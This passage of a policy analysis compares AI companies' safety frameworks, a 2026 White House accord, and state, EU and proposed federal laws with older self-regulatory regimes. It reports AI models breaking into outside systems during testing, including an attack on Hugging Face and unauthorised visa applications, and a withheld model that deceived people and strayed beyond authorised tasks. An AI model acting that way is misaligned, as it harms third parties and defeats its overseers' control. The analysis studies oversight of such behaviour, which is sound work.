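The new commitments mostly concern publication. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls public but not binding, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress. Some goals are demanding enough to test. One is to develop an automated method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. Another goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. Anthropic announced that it had met this goal about five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, then set more detailed goals for the projects. The original goal had the same weakness as Responsible Care's rules, because a company could satisfy either by starting an activity.

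Risk reports are more substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. The report must also describe any gap between the company's safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has never published a comparable report on any reactor.

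The company had already written one such report. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming hard and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although it believed the policy did not require one.

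In certain circumstances, outside experts must review Anthropic's risk reports, with access to all or nearly all of the text, and publish their criticism. When version 3.0 came out, none of the company's models met the conditions for a compulsory review, though it was running trial reviews. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that helps choose the board, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. Management therefore has less control over these reviews than crypto exchanges had over their proof-of-reserves checks. Reviewers can't order Anthropic to change anything, though their criticism can embarrass it.

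Employees may be a more effective check than reviewers because they see things reviewers don't. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report violations of the policy, and it promises not to retaliate. It has not published how many reports it receives.

### A release that OpenAI called off

The best evidence that internal standards can bind a company comes from OpenAI. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more than earlier models had and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised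 to do. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

An internal test was evidently enough to stop a major release, even though giving it up was expensive and no regulator had ordered it. Few of the regimes in earlier decades have a similar example.

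The circumstances make this a weaker test than it looks. OpenAI's models had recently broken into other organisations' computers, and its leaders were about to meet the president to discuss safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the break-ins. The company backed its safety staff this time, when the public was watching, and public alarm may explain the change at least as well as the standard itself.

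The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). Outsiders may not have been able to predict the decision from OpenAI's published rules. Its April 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but none for deceptiveness in general.

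A decision not to release a model also comes too late for some dangers. In several of the year's incidents, the models were still being tested when they reached other people's systems. A framework whose safeguards apply only to release would not have prevented those incidents.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Those incidents prompted a new set of promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during evaluations, along with disclosures from OpenAI and Meta. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) traces the latest push for safety to an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

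On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.) The companies agreed on four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They must cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
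- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is more specific about organisation than the 2023 text, and it covers the testing phase, where the incidents occurred. It sets no capability thresholds and does not require companies to withhold a model. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also made the usual argument from expertise, saying the models are so complex that they are very hard for outsiders to examine. The text leaves open whether governments should later turn the four steps into law.

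In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NPR also noted that the companies already did, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged in the accord. As with the metal finishers' programme, it will be hard to tell how much of the result is due to the accord.

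The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set some. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

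The auditors will therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. That may be sensible, since an auditor can help a company write verifiable standards. But the standards are internal, so each company may write its own, as members of Responsible Care did. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

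In October the task force also told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this demand, the task force's first action, to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. If the companies comply, the government will learn of failures that it would otherwise hear about late or never.

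### Rating the promises

The company frameworks and the Joint Commitment can be rated on the same six features as the older regimes. The ratings are as of early December 2026 and exclude the laws in California, New York and the EU that now cover some of the same matters.

| Feature | Company frameworks | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Broad membership | Partly: most leading developers, but only 12 of the 20 that promised one | Partly: six companies |
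| Precise rules | Partly: detailed for some risks, open for the most capable models | No: standards due in January |
| Outside checks | Partly: some outside testing and review, seldom compulsory | Promised, with no date for results |
| Costly sanctions | No | No |
| Independent judge | No, with a partial exception at Anthropic | Partly, if board committees prove independent |
| Backstop | No | No formal one; pressure from the White House |
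| Enforced | Partly: a few known cases | Too early to tell |

Incomplete membership is less of a problem than it was for the chemical industry, because few companies can afford to build frontier models. But the gaps still matter. Microsoft and Amazon, which both promised frameworks in Seoul, have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese developer.

Sanctions are the weakest entry. A company that breaks its framework may lose customers, staff or reputation, but none of these losses is certain. Private lawsuits could become more expensive. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which they say violated a California law on computer access. A successful suit would punish OpenAI for the harm done to others, whether or not the company had followed its own policy.

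The FTC could in principle act against a company that misled its customers about safety, as it has over privacy promises. But Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The older cases also suggest asking who in the industry loses when one company breaks the rule. Each break-in brought suspicion on every AI developer, and a catastrophe would probably bring much harsher rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for utilities. But a company that tests less releases its model sooner, and it loses nothing if the danger never materialises. Rivals can't police testing the way advertisers police one another, because OpenAI can't see whether Anthropic rushed its tests.

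Most of the evidence needed for a firmer rating is not public. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models have come close to a threshold, how often safety staff asked for a delay, or how often executives refused. The known cases come from company announcements and leaks. Companies have reason to publicise releases they called off, and leaks tend to reveal warnings they ignored, so neither source shows what usually happens.

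## From AI company policies to law

In September 2025 California became the first American state to make frontier AI safety frameworks compulsory, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

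### What California copied

SB 53 covers companies that train a frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which must each write, publish and comply with a framework.

The framework must cover ten subjects. Most come directly from existing company policies. These subjects include capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, outside testing and the security of model weights. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

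All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The act counts only three kinds of incident: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control.

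California also added enforcement and protections that a voluntary policy can't supply. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Employees who work on safety can report dangers to the attorney general and can sue if the company retaliates.

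### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the March 2026 amendment brought the law into line with California's.

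Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three state laws, and the table adds the EU's rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
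| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵, or chosen by the regulator |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Follow and give to the regulator, if the company signs the code |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
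| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The audit is Illinois's main addition. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These terms are much stricter than those of the crypto exchanges' proof-of-reserves checks.

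The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice completed in July 2025 supplies details that the act leaves out, and companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code also covers dangers that American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

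Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the laws cover, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that only three models were above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The actual number above the American threshold could be higher.

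### Did only the modest bills pass?

CSIS compared six state bills and found that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The clearest failure was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included a shutdown requirement.

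The bills that passed lost provisions on the way. California added a requirement for outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, while the final version only has another department recommend changes to the legislature. New York dropped its bill's audits, whistleblower protection and ban on risky releases.

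This supports the finding, but six bills are a small sample, and two of them were still pending. The bills also weren't independent of each other. CSIS itself describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards SB 53 once it had passed, and many of the same companies, experts and campaigners worked on several of the bills.

Stricter versions sometimes had support among legislators, too. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the ban on risky releases, but the governor objected in both states. Illinois then kept the audits that the other two states had dropped, in a bill that passed the state Senate 52 to 5. It is safer to conclude that governors and companies had settled on a mild template by late 2025, and that Illinois tightened it within a year.

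Companies helped to spread that template. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency law. OpenAI endorsed the state laws as the basis of a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The electric utilities also promoted their own bill, but it would have held every company to common standards with penalties, whereas the AI template lets each company set most of its own standard.

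### A rule the company can rewrite

SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may change them at any time. If a change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to agree with the justification.

Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model that passes more than 20% of a set of tests on biological weapons, and its new model passes 25%. If the company releases it anyway, it has broken the law and could pay up to $1 million. If it first raises the limit to 30%, the release complies with the framework. It could change the limit on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish its reasons on March 31. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, so it couldn't hide the result entirely.

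A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause, and because that promise wasn't in the compliance framework, it didn't have to satisfy the California law. Even if the promise had been in the framework, the company would only have had to explain the change.

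The law does set a minimum for procedure. A company can't leave out one of the ten subjects, abandon its framework secretly or lie about following it. These rules matter because a company under pressure to release a model may find it easier to ignore a private policy than to publish a weaker one. But the law sets almost no minimum for safety itself, and the threat of a penalty could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks. Similarly, online platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code just before it gained legal weight.

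The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York also lack a clear way to verify that a company follows its framework. Illinois's audit addresses that problem but not the problem of weak frameworks, because an auditor must report that a company complied even if the framework it followed is weak. Responsible Care's auditors faced much the same limitation.

EU law is stronger than California's on this point. Under the code, a company may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. But the AI Act requires the company to reduce risks, so the European Commission can also ask whether those criteria were good enough, whereas a California court would mainly ask whether the company had followed them.

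### The case for starting with transparency

Supporters of SB 53 don't claim that it makes AI safe. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check that evidence.

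*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains the reasoning as a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. A disclosure law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

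Anthropic's trouble with its quick biology tests supports this argument. A statute that required those tests in 2023 would have been out of date by 2026, though a legislature could avoid this problem by setting a goal and letting a regulator choose the tests.

Disclosure helps only if someone receives the right information, and California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries after a loss of control or the theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins caused no known deaths, so unless a model also deceived its developer in this way, the company probably had no duty to report them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies were investigating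 tens of thousands of failed experiments.

Ziosi and the other authors accept that California needs to do more. They want it to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, to strengthen outside evaluation, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.)

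Others think the time for gathering evidence is over. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that transparency "will continue to fall short" without them. Starting with disclosure is easier to defend if stricter rules follow when the evidence arrives, but a disclosure law becomes a way to forestall those rules if companies use it to argue that no further law is needed.

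### Enforcement so far

Public information about enforcement is scarce. The main duties under New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of those reports at the start of 2027.

In the best-known accusation under SB 53, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a rule can be hard to enforce against the company that wrote it,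 because the company can claim to know best what the rule meant.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the class action over the Hugging Face attack relies on a different law. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The state laws could face challenges. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to contest state AI laws in court. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's act may be less vulnerable than California's to a claim that it interferes with trade between states, because it covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York.

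The EU may act first. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's stricter law would not apply to these incidents, which California's reporting rules probably don't cover either.

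### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic decided to give only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, rather than release it to the public, because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS treats this as evidence of both the promise and the limits of self-regulation, since Anthropic kept its word but "no authority could have compelled that decision".

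The White House then considered reviewing powerful models before release. The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary, letting companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is responsible for the testing. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that year it made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

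The government soon showed that it could also compel companies. On June 12 it used export controls to bar people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA-style regulator for AI, reports that the ban forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

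CSIS's claim that nobody could have compelled Anthropic therefore looks too strong. But export controls weren't designed for judging whether a model is safe, and a company can't prepare for a standard that officials haven't published. Companies are regulating themselves under a threat of government compulsion that depends on who is in the White House and can change from week to week.

### Plans for a supervised SRO

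Several people have proposed replacing this improvisation with a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Thomas published a first version in April 2026. According to his later account, Google proposed a similar body in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one that industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

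These plans broadly agree that models should meet common standards before release, but they leave open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that failed. Thomas's plan is the most detailed:

- Membership. Every American developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The government supervisor would update the threshold, because members might set it to suit themselves.
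- Board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat by right.
- Rules. The organisation's staff would draft them, and the supervisor would have to approve each one. It could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the organisation's answer was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to write one.
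- Testing. Staff would audit companies throughout a model's life. Even a model for internal use would have to pass safety tests before the company could use it.
- Funding. Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so the organisation wouldn't depend on a few AI developers.

Thomas would split CAISI and build the supervisor around its testing staff. He thinks the SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory body but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

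The organisation would need a statute to have full powers, but it could start without one. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can protect voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. The companies would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed the guidelines. Congress could later make membership compulsory, as it did for securities dealers.

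### Objections and replies

The most obvious danger is that the industry would control its own regulator, as Nasdaq's dealers did in the 1990s. Thomas relies mainly on a majority of independent governors to prevent this. But under his plan, a new independent governor would need the support of majorities of both the industry and the independent governors. On a board with eight independent governors and six from industry, three industry governors could block any candidate they considered too strict. If two independent seats stayed empty as a result, the independent governors would lose their majority. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not appoint one. Letting the supervisor fill a seat after a deadline would solve this, but it would make the board somewhat less independent.

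Having few members brings risks as well as benefits. Two or three companies could dominate the elections, and the whole industry might tacitly agree to enforce the rules leniently. Thomas replies that rules burden some companies more than others, so at least one will usually want a given rule enforced. This is plausible if the organisation's staff can see what each company does, since rivals can't. INPO also has few members, but electric utilities had much less to hide from one another than AI developers do.

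Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor could approve, replace and enforce the rules itself, which should help answer the constitutional objection that Congress had handed public power to a private body. It would not settle the constitutional disputes over appointments and jury trials that FINRA also faces. Thomas also wants only the board to be able to remove its members, to protect them from political pressure, but that would make it harder to argue that the government was in charge.

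Antitrust law is a problem because companies that agree to delay risky models are also agreeing to sell less, as the American broadcasters did when they limited advertising. The Defense Production Act might protect a voluntary body from antitrust liability, and Congress could exempt a permanent one.

The organisation would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Thomas proposes salaries of about $1 million a year and borrowing temporary staff from members, much as INPO borrows specialists from utilities. Without experts of its own, the supervisor would have little choice but to approve whatever the organisation sent it, but civil service pay makes them harder to hire.

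Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory create an ordinary agency with high salaries and industry funding, but argues that in practice it gives such flexibility only to self-regulatory bodies. This is a reasonable prediction about Congress, but it is not evidence that a private body would regulate AI better than a well-funded public one.

### The bills in Congress

Early federal proposals were modeled on state laws and would have overridden them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they backed the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as setting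 uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The proposals became much stricter after the summer's break-ins. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones as they stood on December 4:

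| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety standards | The government sets them | The government must approve each release | No binding federal standards |
| Republican backers | One | None | None |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

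Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves. Some of the industry's own proposals are milder. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim favours strict regulation, but the criticism is consistent with the forestalling model, which predicts that companies will offer a mild rule when a strict one becomes likely.

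None of these bills is close to passing. Like the crypto bill, they expire in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### Comparison with earlier codification

AI fits the earlier pattern in that legislators borrowed from a text the industry had already written. California did this only two years after Anthropic's first policy, while the same step took 37 years for the power grid. But the closest precedent is probably the EU's treatment of crypto white papers, where the law also prescribes what a company's document must cover, usually without requiring official approval.

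Elsewhere, legislators often tightened the rules they borrowed from industry, as Japan did for crypto exchanges. California's legislators had no common threshold to tighten, because each AI company had set its own, and they didn't choose one themselves.

The timing is more unusual, because no disaster preceded SB 53 and nobody had published a test as damaging as the FTC's survey of children's websites. A vetoed bill, an expert report and growing concern about the technology were enough, perhaps because the law required so little that companies weren't already doing. The stricter federal bills look more like the usual response to a trigger event, since they followed the break-ins of 2026. The power grid bill also had wide support after a crisis, but took two more years to pass.

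A supervised SRO would be harder to create for AI than it was for stockbrokers or the grid, where Congress was able to build on the exchanges and NERC, which already had staff, rules and experience checking their members. The Frontier Model Forum brings the main developers together, but it has never disciplined one. The nearest precedents are the NASD and Japan's crypto association, which their industries set up after a law was already in place. Both were slow or lenient at important moments, even though a government agency supervised them.
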